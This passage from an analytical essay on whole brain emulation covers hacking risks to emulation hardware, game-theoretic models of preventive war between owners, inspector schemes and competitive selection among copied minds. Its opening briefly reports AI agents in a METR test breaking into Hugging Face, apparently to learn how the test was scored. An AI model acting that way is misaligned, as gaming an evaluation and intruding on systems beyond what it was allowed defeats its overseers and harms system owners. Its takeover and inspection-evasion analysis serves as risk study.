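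The break-in at Hugging Face is also weak evidence of what people would do. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, and about 500 of them did not join in. An emulated engineer might refuse because she thought burglary was wrong, or agree because she was loyal to the government that ordered it. The number of AI agents that took part therefore can't be used to predict how many of her copies would refuse or agree.

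AI agents are better evidence about the security of the computers that emulations would run on. Many copies of an agent can find ways into a network that experts have designed and reviewed, for a few hundred dollars each time. Human thieves could use such agents to steal emulations, so this matters even if no emulation ever becomes a hacker.

This evidence comes from an unusual period, though, because attackers' tools improved greatly within a year, before most defenders had time to respond. Emulations of particular people are probably decades away. If AI keeps improving until then, security will depend mostly on whose AI is better. The Orion's Arm contributor expected that a highly competent AI could hack or enslave an emulation relatively easily. If governments halt AI development instead, thieves will still have the models they have already downloaded, but by then defenders will have had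 decades to find and repair the flaws those models can exploit.

### What a careful owner could do

A data centre built for emulations should be easier to protect than an ordinary company network, which has to support old software, email and thousands of employees. NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed to AI that can uncover longstanding weaknesses. Haigh says the tools to protect them already exist. Much of today's insecurity therefore seems to come from a failure to pay for protection, which a programme that spends billions on scanning could afford.

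The owner of a computer running emulations could use AI or emulated programmers to find and repair its flaws before thieves find them. The British government has begun working out how to use advanced AI in its own defence, as DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) describes, and AISI's engineers have used it to look for configuration errors in their research platform. Defenders can see their own source code, and one repair can protect every machine that runs it. But a thief may need only one serious flaw, so defenders have to find them all. If the late programme assigned 1,000 of its 10,000 emulations to this work, they would do 500 person-years of it in six months. Repairs also have to reach the machines quickly, and Haigh advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days.

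Verified software goes further, because programmers write a precise description of what a program should do and then prove mathematically that the code matches it. This is slow, and so far they have managed it mainly for fairly small programs. An emulation cluster might suit the method, because it could do without most of the software on an office computer. A proof would still not protect against a fault in a chip, a mistake in the description, or an employee who gives away a password.

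Isolating the computers is simpler, and a remote thief can't reach a machine with no outside connection. Campus Technology lists stricter isolation among OpenAI's protections for Astra, along with monitoring and encrypted checkpoints (saved copies of a model). Encryption would also protect an emulation's saved states, because a stolen file would be useless without the key.

But isolated emulations can't sell their work online or run a police force. The late programme could connect a tenth of its processors and isolate the rest. The connected part would hold 1,000 emulations and earn $200,000 an hour, but a thief who got into it could copy everyone working there. If the engineer worked in both parts, a thief could still steal her from the connected one. The owner should use a different original for outside work, which is another reason to scan more than one person.

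Isolation is also easy to get wrong. Zero Energy had help from a specialist security company and a design review by the NCSC, but its router was still misconfigured.

Finally, an owner who already resets his emulations every morning could also reset all the other software on the machines. If this removed every intruder, the recovery rate in the spread model would be about 30 a month, so theft would spread only if each stolen processor led to more than one new theft a day. But the thief could come back through the same flaw the next morning, and a day may be long enough to copy a small file.

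### Which danger weak security feeds

The example programme owns only 0.5% of the world's processors, so even if it protects its own building perfectly, how easy processor time is to steal also depends on other owners' security. In the early case governments would need to protect only the large clusters, but in the late case they would have to worry about every company with 20 processors. ITPro reports that a planned British law would bring data centres under stricter security rules and require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Prompt reports would help other owners find stolen machines sooner.

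In the early case, weak security mostly makes takeover harder, because the leader can't stay six months ahead of a rival that copies its files in two weeks. The downside is that two owners then have emulations instead of one, possibly running copies of the same three people.

The late case is less predictable, because anyone with stolen processors could start their own population. There might be many gangs of thieves at first, but under the spread model one gang could end up with most of the stolen processors. Suppose that owners win back processors at a rate of 0.5 a month, and that one gang has a *b* of 1 and another has 0.9. Once the better gang holds half of all processors, the other loses them faster than it can steal new ones, and its holdings shrink by about 5% a month.

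Strong security makes conflict less likely, because owners have less to fear from each other, but it also protects a leader's monopoly. If a ruler has staffed his police with emulations, good security keeps out both foreign saboteurs and the domestic resistance. Eckersley and Sandberg's condition is therefore more reassuring about conflict between states than about a takeover by an owner.

Even security that prevents most thefts may not be good enough for owners to trust. An owner who expects a rival to steal or erase his emulations has a reason to attack first.

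## Test whether rival emulations would go to war

Fear of theft alone does not make a war worthwhile. Suppose two equally strong owners claim the same stock of chips, worth $10 billion, and a war would destroy a fifth of its value. Each can expect $4 billion from fighting, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $4 billion.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational leaders ever fail to reach such a deal, and found two answers convincing. Leaders may misjudge each other because they hide their strength or willingness to fight in the hope of better terms. They may also see a deal that both prefer to war but be unable to trust each other to keep it. Fearon's models are about states, so applying them to emulations is only an illustration.

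### Secrets and surprise attacks

In 1904 Russia's leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better information, but Fearon explains that it could not use that information to win concessions. The Russians had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its army, and revealing the war plan would have helped them counter it.

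Emulation owners would have the same difficulty. If one owner finds a flaw that lets him into another's data centres and reveals it to extract a concession, the other repairs it. If he only hints at the flaw, the other can't tell whether he is bluffing. Rivals may also misjudge how many emulations an owner's chips can run, because they can't see improvements in his software.

Defensive steps can also look like preparations for attack. Political scientists call it a security dilemma when one state's efforts to protect itself make another less safe. A thousand emulated programmers searching widely used software for flaws could be repairing their owner's machines or planning to break into his rival's. Moving saved emulations to a bunker protects them from thieves, but an owner would do the same before starting a war. Fearon accepts that the dilemma can encourage arms races, but it doesn't explain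 why two frightened states can't reach a bargain.

A large enough first-strike advantage explains why rivals might fight even when both prefer peace to a fight. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, though each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. Repeated dealings usually encourage people to keep their promises, but they don't help here because the victim would be dead and unable to retaliate.

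Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a formula for how large the advantage has to be. Let *g* be the difference between a side's chance of winning if it strikes first and its chance if it strikes second, and let *d* be the share of the disputed wealth that fighting destroys. No division of the wealth removes both sides' temptation to attack when

*g*(1 − *d*) > *d*

If fighting destroys a fifth of the wealth, *g* has to exceed 25 percentage points. If whoever strikes first wins 80% of the time, each owner expects 64% of the wealth from a surprise attack, and no division can give both of them that much. If the first to strike wins only 55% of the time, each expects 44%, so an even split is safe.

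Saved states should reduce the advantage of striking first, because an owner can keep them in several countries and restart his emulations after an attack. But he also needs hardware to run them on. In the invented example's early case, each emulation needs 20,000 linked processors, so destroying one or two buildings could stop the programme for months. In the late case, the programme could spread its 10,000 emulations over many small sites, which would be hard to bomb, although an attacker might still break into all of them through one software flaw.

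Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. He thinks they mostly make other disputes harder to settle. European leaders in July 1914 believed strongly in attacking first, but they had already lived at peace with the same weapons, and the advantage did not worry them until late in the crisis. Fearon's argument is less reassuring about emulations, because their owners would have no experience of living at peace with the new weapons.

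### When a leader expects to be overtaken

Fearon considers preventive motives more common. A state with such a motive attacks to stop a rival from overtaking it. The declining state may fear the peace terms it will have to accept once the rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. The two states face a commitment problem because the rival would promise restraint to avoid an attack while it is weak, but nobody can hold it to that promise later.

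A simple two-period model shows when the problem leads to war. Two owners compete for wealth worth 1 in each period. The leader would win a war in the first period with probability *p*, or a war in the second with probability *q*. Fighting destroys a share *d* of the wealth from then on, and the winner keeps the rest. Attacking in the first period is therefore worth 2*p*(1 − *d*) to the leader.

If the leader waits, the most it can get in the first period is everything, or 1. In the second period, the stronger rival only has to offer what the leader could expect from fighting at that point, which is *q*(1 − *d*). The leader attacks if

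2*p*(1 − *d*) > 1 + *q*(1 − *d*)

With *p* = 0.9 and *d* = 0.2, attacking is worth 1.44. If the leader expects its chance of winning to fall to *q* = 0.2, waiting is worth 1.16, so it attacks. If it expects the chance to fall only to *q* = 0.8, waiting is worth 1.64 and peace is possible. Attacking and waiting are worth the same at *q* = 0.55.

Powell's version extends much further into the future and assumes that the declining side keeps whatever is saved by avoiding war. It predicts war if the fall in the leader's chance of winning, multiplied by 1 − *d*, exceeds *d*. With *d* at 0.2, the product is 0.56 for the large fall and 0.08 for the small one, so both tests predict war only for the large fall.

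To connect this with the speed of technical progress, assume that an owner's chance of winning equals his share of the two sides' combined capacity. A leader with nine times its rival's capacity then has a 90% chance. If each period lasts six months and the leader has run out of improvements, its decision depends on how fast the rival grows:

| Rival's capacity doubles every | Rival's growth in six months | Leader's later chance (*q*) | Value of waiting | Leader's better choice |
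|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 64-fold | 0.12 | 1.10 | Attack (1.44) |
| Three months | 4-fold | 0.69 | 1.55 | Wait |
| Year | 1.4-fold | 0.86 | 1.69 | Wait |

Growth is harmless in this model if both sides grow equally fast, because their chances of winning stay the same. War becomes attractive when one side rapidly gains on the other. This also supports Eckersley and Sandberg's preference for early emulation on slow computers, since gradual change gives a declining leader less reason to attack.

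Theft could shift power just as quickly. In the early case, a rival that already had a cluster could catch up about two weeks after stealing a saved state and the software. If the leader discovered the theft, it would have those two weeks to bomb the cluster, and the thief could offer little to reassure the leader.

The risk of preventive war depends more on how quickly the owners' relative strength shifts than on how many owners there are. An owner about to be overtaken has a reason to attack even if it has only one rival, while ten owners whose relative strength hardly changes have little reason to. The number of owners still matters somewhat, because ten owners make 45 pairs that might fight.

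A weaker owner might demand processors in exchange for peace. Powell explains that a series of small concessions need not lead to war if each shifts the balance of power only slightly, but a concession that suddenly makes the other side much stronger can. In the early case, a rival with a scan but only 19,000 processors can't run an emulation, and another 1,000 would let it run one. In the late case, the rival could already run 950 emulations, and 20 more processors would add one. Handing over a saved state would be dangerous in both cases if the rival had plenty of processors but had not scanned anyone.

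An owner who is growing stronger could instead give away some of that new strength so that others have less reason to attack. Fearon notes that European powers that gained territory were expected to let their neighbours make compensating gains, and sometimes did. Processors would suit such deals because officials can count them, but an owner could still get ahead of rivals by secretly improving software.

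### Whether superorganisms would fear retaliation

Shulman thinks a society of superorganisms would be much more willing to risk huge losses, because a superorganism's members accept deletion for the group's aims. He imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. A surprise attack by one would completely destroy the other, but the victim's retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. If those inhabitants value their own lives, the attack is a disaster for them. But a superorganism could quickly replace its lost members as it built new hardware with the spoils of war. Shulman considers such losses no worse for a superorganism than the daily deletion and replacement of its members.

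Suppose that *d* is 0.9 in the two-period test for people who value their lives. Even certain victory is then worth only 0.2 to them, much less than the 1 they could get in the first period by waiting. In this test, no leader attacks if war destroys half or more of what it values. But if a superorganism counts only the output it loses while rebuilding, the same retaliation might reduce what it values by no more than the 20% in the worked case. It would then have a good reason to attack a fast-growing rival.

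How easily a superorganism could rebuild depends on how much hardware survives. An attack that destroys the enemy would leave few of its chip factories and power stations to seize, and retaliation would destroy many of the attacker's own. If the late programme lost 90% of its processors, it could still run 1,000 emulations. Growing back to 10,000 would take 3.3 doublings, or just over three months if capacity doubles every month and more than three years if it doubles every year. Without factories, even the slower rate might be impossible. A third power that had stayed out of the war would then face a victor with a tenth of its former strength.

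The early programme would have 20,000 processors left. They could run one emulation if they were all in the same building, and none if they were scattered.

Saved states are more likely to survive, because an owner could store them on hard drives in a mine on another continent. An enemy that expected this would threaten something harder to replace. Copies willing to die for their country would presumably care if retaliation killed the people who lived there, so a superorganism that served a nation would still have a lot to lose. One that cared only about its own growth would be much harder to deter, though an enemy could still threaten the factories it needed.

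### Fast emulations and angry humans

Human leaders may also be too slow to prevent a war. During a week-long summit, emulations running at ten times human speed would have the equivalent of 70 days to plan an attack. Bombers would fly no faster, but emulated programmers could break into computers while ministers were still negotiating. Emulated diplomats could negotiate at the same speed, but a government that let them settle a crisis alone would be letting them decide whether to go to war.

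Shulman infers from standard economic models that emulations might double the size of an economy every few weeks or less. At that pace, a treaty that took six months to ratify could be based on a balance of power that no longer existed. Such fast growth seems very unlikely in the early case, when few emulations can run and each costs $40,000 an hour.

Shulman also expects cheap emulations to push wages for most jobs below what humans need to live on. People who lost their income might attack data centres or support a government that promised to shut them down. In the early case, emulations cost too much to take anyone's job. In the late case, the world's 40 million processors could run two million emulations, which could do the work of about eight million full-time employees by working nonstop. That could ruin some professions, but lowering wages in most jobs would take many more chips.

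Sharing the profits might be cheaper for owners than guarding every substation, but workers would have to believe the payments would continue. Workers can strike or cut the power while the economy still needs them, but they would lose this leverage as emulations and robots replaced them. Powell finds that the mechanism behind preventive war also appears in models of coups and civil wars. Workers who expected to become powerless might likewise revolt while they still had leverage. Giving them shares in the emulation companies at the start would be more credible than promising to pay them later.

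### What could keep the peace

Trade makes war more expensive. In the worked case with *q* = 0.2, the leader wants to attack if war would cost 20% of the wealth, but not if it would cost 37.5% or more, so the prospect of losing a valuable trading partner could be enough to prevent war. But emulations could weaken this restraint. A conqueror who captured the saved state of his rival's best lawyer could run her himself instead of paying for her time, although he would still have to get her to cooperate.

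Coalitions can discourage an attack by reducing the leader's chance of winning. If an alliance cut that chance from 0.9 to 0.6, attacking would be worth 0.96 to the leader and waiting would be worth at least 1, however much weaker the leader expected to become. This favours having more than two owners, but each ally may hope that the others will do the fighting. An alliance that takes a year to organise may also provoke the attack it was meant to prevent, because the leader would have a better chance of winning before it forms than after.

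Eth, Foust and Whale were more optimistic in *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014). Their study, completed in 2013, examined whether emulation would be possible by 2063 and how people would use it. They found it especially uncertain whether engineers would develop tiny probes that could record large amounts of data inside living brains, and whether the culture around emulation would become cooperative or competitive. From these two uncertainties they developed four scenarios, and judged the most likely to be one in which emulation succeeds and people use it for "moderately cooperative ends".

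This is only weak evidence for peace. Eth and colleagues treated cooperation as one of the uncertainties that distinguished their scenarios, so the result depends on their judgement of how people would behave. The most likely of four scenarios could also have a probability well below half. And rivals that cooperate moderately in ordinary times could still go to war when one side suddenly gains a lead.

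Deterrence also uses up resources every year. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. Powell uses this example to show that a state may attack even when it could deter its rival. An owner who had to keep a tenth of his emulations on guard permanently might prefer a war that destroyed a fifth of his capacity, if he was sure of winning and could rebuild. If rebuilding took a year and he lost a fifth of that year's output, two years without guard duty would make up the loss.

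### Inspectors copied from both sides

Inspections could make deterrence cheaper and promises more credible. Shulman proposes joint teams made up of copies from each side's lineage, which would work roughly as follows:

1. Each side contributes copies of an emulation whose loyalty it trusts.
2. The copies run together inside a program that protects them from tampering. Its code is public, so each side can check it.
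3. The team enters the other side's territory and looks for forbidden weapons or experiments. All its members check the sensor data together.
4. Each member has its own means of warning the outside world about a violation.
5. The team's other messages are short and public, which makes it harder to hide secrets in them.
6. The owners regularly reset the inspectors to saved states, so that they forget any military secrets they have seen.

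Governments keep human inspectors out of sensitive sites partly because the inspectors remember what they see. Emulated inspectors could go almost anywhere if they forgot what they saw afterward.

The early programme could hardly spare the hardware for even a small team of inspectors. One from each side would occupy 40,000 processors, a fifth of the total. In the late case, a team of ten would need only 200 processors, or 0.1%. But a forbidden emulation would then need only 20, so it would be easier to hide and inspectors would have far more places to search.

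Whoever controls the machines that run the inspectors could also cheat. An altered chip might feed the team false images or copy its members so that the host could rehearse lies on them, and checking the program's code would not reveal the alteration. The two sides could run the team on jointly built machines in a neutral country, but the team's cameras would still be on the host's territory.

Resets also make inspectors forget clues. An inspector who finds an unexplained power cable on Monday and another on Thursday might become suspicious, but one who starts each day from the same saved state won't remember the first cable when they find the second. A sealed record that only later inspectors could read would help, but it would also preserve some of the secrets the resets were supposed to erase.

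The alarm system has a similar problem. If any inspector can raise the alarm alone, one side can have its copies invent a violation to justify an attack. If all the inspectors have to agree, a cheating side can tell its copies to stay silent. The safest compromise seems to be letting any inspector trigger a second inspection rather than immediate punishment, provided that the second team arrives before the cheater has gained a decisive lead. With capacity doubling every month, a two-month delay would let the cheater quadruple its capacity.

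Joint inspection would therefore work best when power shifts slowly, which is also when preventive war is least tempting. It could still spare owners from keeping thousands of emulations on guard, and the participants could monitor chip factories and large computing clusters even if they missed a few hidden server cabinets. But a treaty that only banned attacks would leave each owner free to copy whichever emulations brought him the most money and power.

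## Work out which emulations competition would multiply

An owner who copies his most profitable emulations and deletes the others changes what kinds of people exist as emulations, whether or not he means to. If many owners do this for years, emulations evolve by natural selection, which needs only three conditions.

For selection to act on emulations, they have to vary. Emulations of different people do, and copies of the same person come to differ over time. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, suggested that an emulation with a million copies would even try to be unlike them, since he believed that identical twins who live together differ more than twins raised apart. Descendants also have to resemble their parents. A human child inherits half of each parent's genes and none of their training, whereas a copied emulation starts with everything its predecessor knew and wanted. Finally,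 some variants have to leave more copies than others, which will happen if processors go to the emulations that earn or achieve the most.

Which traits spread depends on how an emulation gets more processors. It might get them by working well, asking for little, pleasing its owner or stealing them.

### How free copying lowers wages

Hanson's example is an emulated contract lawyer who doesn't care whether more copies of her exist. An investor offers to pay for one. She would keep her husband, her paintings and her job, and the copy would start with none of them. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which depends on whether it could earn enough for the lowest standard of living she would accept. She might agree even if the copy began in debt for its own hardware.

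Each new copy adds to the supply of legal work and lowers its price. She keeps agreeing to be copied until another copy could expect to earn only her minimum. Most lawyers might refuse such terms, but investors can repeatedly copy the few who accept, so the price of legal work falls to about the lowest that any capable emulated lawyer will accept. Many other lawyers lose their jobs, and a large share of those still working are copies of her.

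Few people today would work for bare survival, so at first wages stay higher because the lawyers refuse to work for so little. Hanson expects this to change, because each fall in wages leaves more copies of those who accept it. Investors would speed this up by looking for capable people who demand unusually little, since they are the most likely to repay their loans. Wages then fall until they only just cover the cost of running the emulation.

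In the late case of the invented example, an emulation costs $40 an hour to run and customers pay $200 for an hour of its work, which leaves $160 an hour for whoever makes another copy. Wages might not fall to $40, though, because people making copies would also bid up the price of computing, as Shulman points out. If processor rents doubled, wages could fall only to $80, and the owners of the chips would collect the extra $40.

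Hanson (2016) made the forecast more definite in *The Age of Em*. He expects almost all wages to fall to within about four times the cost of hardware and utilities once 1,000 scanned people compete for jobs and engineers have found 1,000 useful adjustments to emulated minds. At a cost of $40, wages could be as high as about $160, which would allow quite comfortable lives. Bayesian Investor (2016), in a review also titled *The Age of Em*, asks whether wages would end up 50% or 1% above subsistence, since emulations could restrain competition a little but less than they would like.

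The result assumes that enough emulations are willing to copy themselves and that they have not organised to avoid competing with each other, according to a passage from the book that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib. The second assumption is doubtful if scans stay expensive. At $3 billion for equipment that scans four brains before it wears out, 1,000 scans would cost $750 billion. A few dozen originals, or a handful of owners, could limit copying and keep prices up much more easily than a thousand could. Hanson thought some families of copies might decide centrally how many copies to make.

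A standard model of competition among a few sellers gives an idea of how many owners it takes. Suppose that a 1% fall in price makes customers buy 2% more emulated work, which is an invented figure. Each of *N* equal owners chooses how much work to sell, taking the others' sales as given, and has enough processors to supply it. If running an emulation costs *c* an hour, the price of its work is

*c* / (1 − 1/(2*N*))

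| Number of owners | Price of an hour's work | Excess over the cost of compute | How much less productive an emulation can be and still cover its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $80 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | $53 | 33% | 25% |
| 10 | $42 | 5% | 5% |
| 50 | $40.40 | 1% | 1% |

The last column shows why small differences between emulations matter. When an hour's work sells for $200, an emulation that is 5% less productive than usual earns $190 and can easily pay for its processors. When an hour's work sells for $40, it earns $38 and has to give them up. An emulation that worked around the clock except for 72 minutes of conversation a day would also lose 5% of its income, unless the conversation made it work better. Hanson expects leisure to survive if it improves work enough to make up for the lost time, and other "frills" to disappear.

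This mechanism would not apply in the early case, because no ordinary customer could afford an emulation. Governments would decide which emulations to run, and they might choose a strategist or a spy over a lawyer.

### How fast a small advantage spreads

Suppose every lineage spends each week's earnings on the next week's processors, and one lineage is 5% more productive than the others. It can then afford 5% more copies each week relative to them, even if the total number of processors never changes. If it starts with a share *p* of the population and gains by a proportion *s* in each cycle of copying, the number of cycles it needs to reach half is

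*n* = ln((1 − *p*)/*p*) / ln(1 + *s*)

With *p* = 1%, the advantage determines the time:

| Extra copying per cycle | Cycles to reach half | Time if a cycle is a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 462 | Almost nine years |
| 5% | 94 | Under two years |
| 20% | 25 | Just under six months |

Ninety-four human generations of 25 years would take about 2,350 years. A lineage with a 5% advantage that began as one emulation in 10,000 would need 189 weeks, only twice as long as a lineage that began as one in 100.

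During the example programme's six-month lead, the lineage with a 5% advantage would grow only from 1% of the population to about 3.5%. Unless advantages are much larger, a takeover attempt in those months would depend on whom the owner chose to scan and copy at the start. Selection becomes important if no one takes over and competition continues for years.

The formula assumes that the advantage stays the same. But a lineage of excellent lawyers would gain less from each new copy as legal work became cheap, and teams that need new ideas might pay for people who think differently. Hanson therefore expects many winners, with most wages going to the 1,000 most productive lineages. He has also warned that early entrants could become hard to dislodge. If hardware is cheap when emulation arrives, copies of the first few dozen people scanned might fill almost every kind of job before anyone else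 has the experience to compete.

### When aggressiveness pays

If taking processors is easier than earning them, the lineages that multiply fastest may not be the best workers. Biologists have a simple model for this, the hawk-dove game, which John Maynard Smith and George Price developed to explain why animals of the same species often threaten each other without fighting to the death.

Two emulations, or two owners, meet over something worth *V*. A fighter always attacks. A sharer splits the prize with another sharer and gives it up to a fighter. When two fighters meet, each has an even chance of winning *V* or of losing the fight, which costs *C*. If a proportion *p* of the population are fighters, the average results are

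Fighter: *p*(*V* − *C*)/2 + (1 − *p*)*V*

Sharer: (1 − *p*)*V*/2

The two are equal when *p* = *V*/*C*. When fighters are rarer than that, they do better than sharers and leave more copies, but when they are more common, they meet each other too often and do worse. The proportion of fighters therefore settles at *V*/*C* as long as the prize is worth less than the loss from defeat. If it is worth more, fighters replace sharers completely.

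These values are invented:

| Situation | *V* | *C* | Stable share of fighters | Meetings that end in a fight | Average loss from fighting per meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defeat is very costly | 20 | 100 | 20% | 4% | 4 |
| Saved states make defeat cheaper | 20 | 25 | 80% | 64% | 16 |
| Saved states, but secure property leaves little to take | 2 | 25 | 8% | 0.6% | 0.16 |

Saved states, which let an emulation restart after losing a fight, cut the damage from each defeat to a quarter. But fights become 16 times as common, so the total damage rises fourfold. Saved states are therefore good for any one emulation but could be very bad for a population of them. If property is also secure, fighting nearly disappears, even though each defeat still does little damage.

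Low wages would also make it less profitable to enslave or steal emulations. Hanson notes that they remove most of the profit from owning slaves. In the late case, a thief who runs a stolen emulation on rented processors makes $160 an hour when its work sells for $200, but only $2 when the price falls to $42. Stealing the processors too would save him the $40 rent. Falling wages would therefore shift thieves' incentives from stealing emulations towards stealing processors.

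The game is useful for seeing which way these changes push, but its percentages are not forecasts. It leaves out several things that would affect emulations:

- Emulations could choose whom to deal with and avoid known thieves, whereas the game pairs them at random.
- A lineage could share with its own copies and attack everyone else. It would suffer few internal fights and could be more dangerous than a lineage of indiscriminate fighters.
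- Rivals would differ in strength, and a strong one might attack only the weak.
- Nobody in the game can call the police or form an alliance.
- The theft of a saved state may involve no visible contest at all.
- The losses count only for the two sides, although a fight over a power station would also hurt the people who depend on it.

The prospects improve if some emulations follow another strategy, fighting to keep what they hold but giving way when someone else holds the prize. If each is the holder half the time, they never fight one another, and each averages 10 when *V* is 20. An emulation that always fights averages −10 among them if defeat subtracts 100, so its strategy dies out. If defeat subtracts 25, it averages 8.75, which is only slightly worse than 10. Respect for property can therefore sustain itself without a government, provided that everyone can tell who holds what. That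 should be easier with a building full of processors than with a saved state that several people claim to own.

### What Bostrom, Shulman and Hanson expect

Bostrom set out the case for pessimism in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), arguing that evolution has no built-in tendency to preserve what humans care about, even though it produced beings who care. In one of his scenarios, emulations gradually hand over parts of their thinking to more efficient standard modules, until nobody is conscious. In another, minds remain conscious but do nothing except work, because humour, play, art and friendship have become a waste of resources. Neither scenario requires violence, and the civilisation might look extremely successful from the outside.

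Shulman described how competition could push owners to make such changes before they understood them. When wages barely cover costs, a lineage that becomes more productive can expand enormously, while one that falls behind cannot pay for its processors. Owners may therefore have to adopt alterations that raise output, even if those alterations might cause insanity or change an emulation's values.

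Suppose ten lineages compete at a wage of $40 an hour, which just covers their costs. A new alteration makes an emulation 10% more productive but has a one-in-five chance of ruining the lineage that adopts it. If the others adopt it and most succeed, the price of the same amount of work falls to about $36, and a lineage that refused loses almost $4 an hour per copy. Refusing would then mean near-certain bankruptcy, while adopting leaves an 80% chance of survival. All ten owners might therefore adopt it, even though they would expect two lineages to be ruined and all would be safer if none adopted it. After five such rounds, only about a third of the original lineages would be left.

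Insanity tends to make an emulation worse at its work, so competition would remove many of the lineages it affected. But competition would not remove an alteration that made an emulation indifferent to cruelty and left it just as productive, because the emulation would earn as much as before. Shulman thinks such changes could eventually produce a population that earlier humans and emulations would have considered worthless.

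Hanson expects markets to select much more likeable people. In the book's *Introduction*, he predicts that most emulations will be copies of the thousand or so humans best suited to their jobs, with the ability and drive of Olympic medallists or heads of state. He expects these emulations to be more cooperative, honest, peaceful and law-abiding than people today. Lineages would be legally liable for their members' actions, so they would police members to protect the lineage's reputation. Emulations would work very hard for very little pay, but they would live in beautiful virtual surroundings without hunger, illness or pain, and most would be glad to exist.

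Some of these traits follow directly from selection for work. An employer will pay less for a lawyer who lies to clients or quarrels with her colleagues. Hanson expects selection to favour lineages that get the best return on their copies over those that make the most copies, so lineages that copy themselves recklessly should also fail in the long run. It is less clear whether the survivors would be happy. One reader of *Superintelligence 18* argued that emulations that cared about luxury would lose to those that cared only about work. Hanson replied that pleasant surroundings need not be distracting. He may be right about scenery, which takes little computing power, but an afternoon with friends uses processor time that could go to work.

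Hanson's forecasts also include some of the losses that worried Bostrom. He expects the desire for children to become rare because raising a child is a poor investment when an owner can copy a trained adult, and he thinks engineers might weaken emulations' interest in art and sex. He differs from Bostrom mainly on how far the process would go and whether its results would be regrettable. He argues that brains are too complex for large capacities to disappear during the period he describes, which might last only a year or two of calendar time, and that the emulations would consider their lives worth living. This is a reasonable reply about the first years of competition, but Bostrom was concerned with where it would end, and Hanson admits that he cannot see far beyond the point at which people learn to redesign minds.

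They also disagree about whether emulations would gain from using force. Hanson's predictions about character depend on emulations earning their processors by selling work to customers who can refuse it. In 1994 he argued that most societies contain groups that could seize power if they coordinated, but that these groups rarely try because each fears being the next victim and has friends in the other groups. He thought violence was more likely between separated groups, so he wanted emulations to live and work among ordinary people, and to borrow from and lend to them. He thought it especially unwise to treat emulations as property.

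That argument works best in a population with many overlapping groups. It is much weaker if copies of one engineer make up 80% of the emulations, because if her copies harmed a minority, no other lineage could do the same to them. Shulman also shows how peaceful productivity could lead to force. A country that allowed the most productive superorganisms might grow so much faster than its neighbours that they would have to copy its methods or risk its army imposing its values on them. The emulations in that army could be as conscientious and cooperative as Hanson expects, at least towards their own side.

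Ordinary humans have a lot at stake in this disagreement. Hanson expects them to earn no wages but to live comfortably on investments, as pensioners do now. Those investments would be very valuable, and humans would be almost unable to defend them. In the hawk-dove game, humans would be sharers with a large *V*, so their safety would depend on institutions that the emulations have their own reasons to maintain.

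If emulations can't gain by using force, Hanson's hard-working professionals are the better guess for the first few years, and the main risk is the slow loss that Bostrom describes. If they can, the same competition could multiply lineages that work well together and rob everyone else. Secure property therefore addresses the worry about aggressiveness, but emulations could still be altered in ways that raise output and sacrifice everything else.

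### What could slow or stop selection

Resetting copies to a saved state keeps their values from drifting, but it does not stop one lineage from replacing another. A lineage that never changed could still grow from 1% of the population to half in 94 weeks. Resets even make selection more effective, because each new copy has exactly the traits that made its lineage successful. But they also limit the supply of new traits. If every owner used resets and nobody altered or retrained the saved states, the most successful lineage would have to come from someone already scanned. That person might be the most ruthless of fifty volunteers, but the copies would still have a human mind.

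Owners could also refuse to copy emulations they considered dangerous. They have an interest in rejecting anyone who might rob them, but they might be pleased to copy someone who would steal from their rivals. Caplan, again on Econlib (2016), predicted that owners would choose "robot-like" people in the first place. Docile workers might be less likely to start a war themselves, but also more likely to fight in one when told to.

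Owners with larger profit margins can afford to be more scrupulous. In the model of competition among a few sellers, a single owner could keep a kind but slow emulation that was 50% less productive than the best without losing money. With two owners, the emulation could be only 25% less productive, and with fifty owners, only 1%. Spreading emulation among more owners makes it harder for any one of them to take over, but even if they never fight, each has less money to spend on anything other than winning.

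Governments could restrict copying by law. Hanson thinks this would take strong global coordination and extensive surveillance, which would be hard to manage. A country that acted alone would grow more slowly than its rivals. He prefers to tax copies and give the proceeds to people who lost their wages. But if every lineage pays the same tax, the most productive one still outcompetes the others, though it makes fewer copies. To change which traits selection favors, a government would have to tax or forbid particular traits or alterations, and inspectors would have to examine emulations' saved states to detect them.

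Some readers of *Superintelligence 18* hoped that treating each lineage as one citizen with a guaranteed income would remove the pressure, since a lineage that multiplied would only divide its own share among more copies. Another reader objected that lineages that spent little on competing would still have to defend their shares against those that spent almost everything on it, whose attacks might be military, political or through computer networks. The proposal assumes an authority with enough power over every lineage to stop all of these attacks, which would make it close to a singleton.

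Bostrom and Shulman both see a singleton as a solution, since it could decide which emulations may be copied and which alterations are allowed. But even if a treaty created it, whoever controlled it would have the irreversible power that makes takeover so dangerous. Bad rules would also last, because no competitor would be left to demonstrate better ones.

Only the lineages that survive until such a treaty is negotiated can take part in it. With a growth advantage of 5% a week, a lineage that starts with 1% of the population has 99% after about 3.6 years, which is less time than many treaties take to negotiate. Shulman therefore suggests choosing, testing and training the first emulations for benevolence, so that the lineages that eventually agree on a singleton still care about human values. This works only if the benevolent lineages are productive enough to last until the agreement, or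 if their owners hold enough of the market to support them at a loss.

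## Decide whether to release emulation code and brain scans

What the first successful project publishes partly determines how many owners compete and whose copies they run. The project keeps its lead if it keeps everything secret, but releasing all its code and brain scans may create hundreds of competitors within weeks, including some it would never have trusted.

### What a project could release

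People who argue for "open" emulation can mean quite different things by it. A project could publish four kinds of material:

| Material | What a recipient could do with it | What the recipient would still need |
|---|---|---|
| General brain data, such as animal connectomes and recordings of single cells | Build and test partial models | A scan of a person and the software to convert and run it |
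| Conversion software, which turns a scan into a model | Make a model of anyone already scanned | A scan, running software and hardware |
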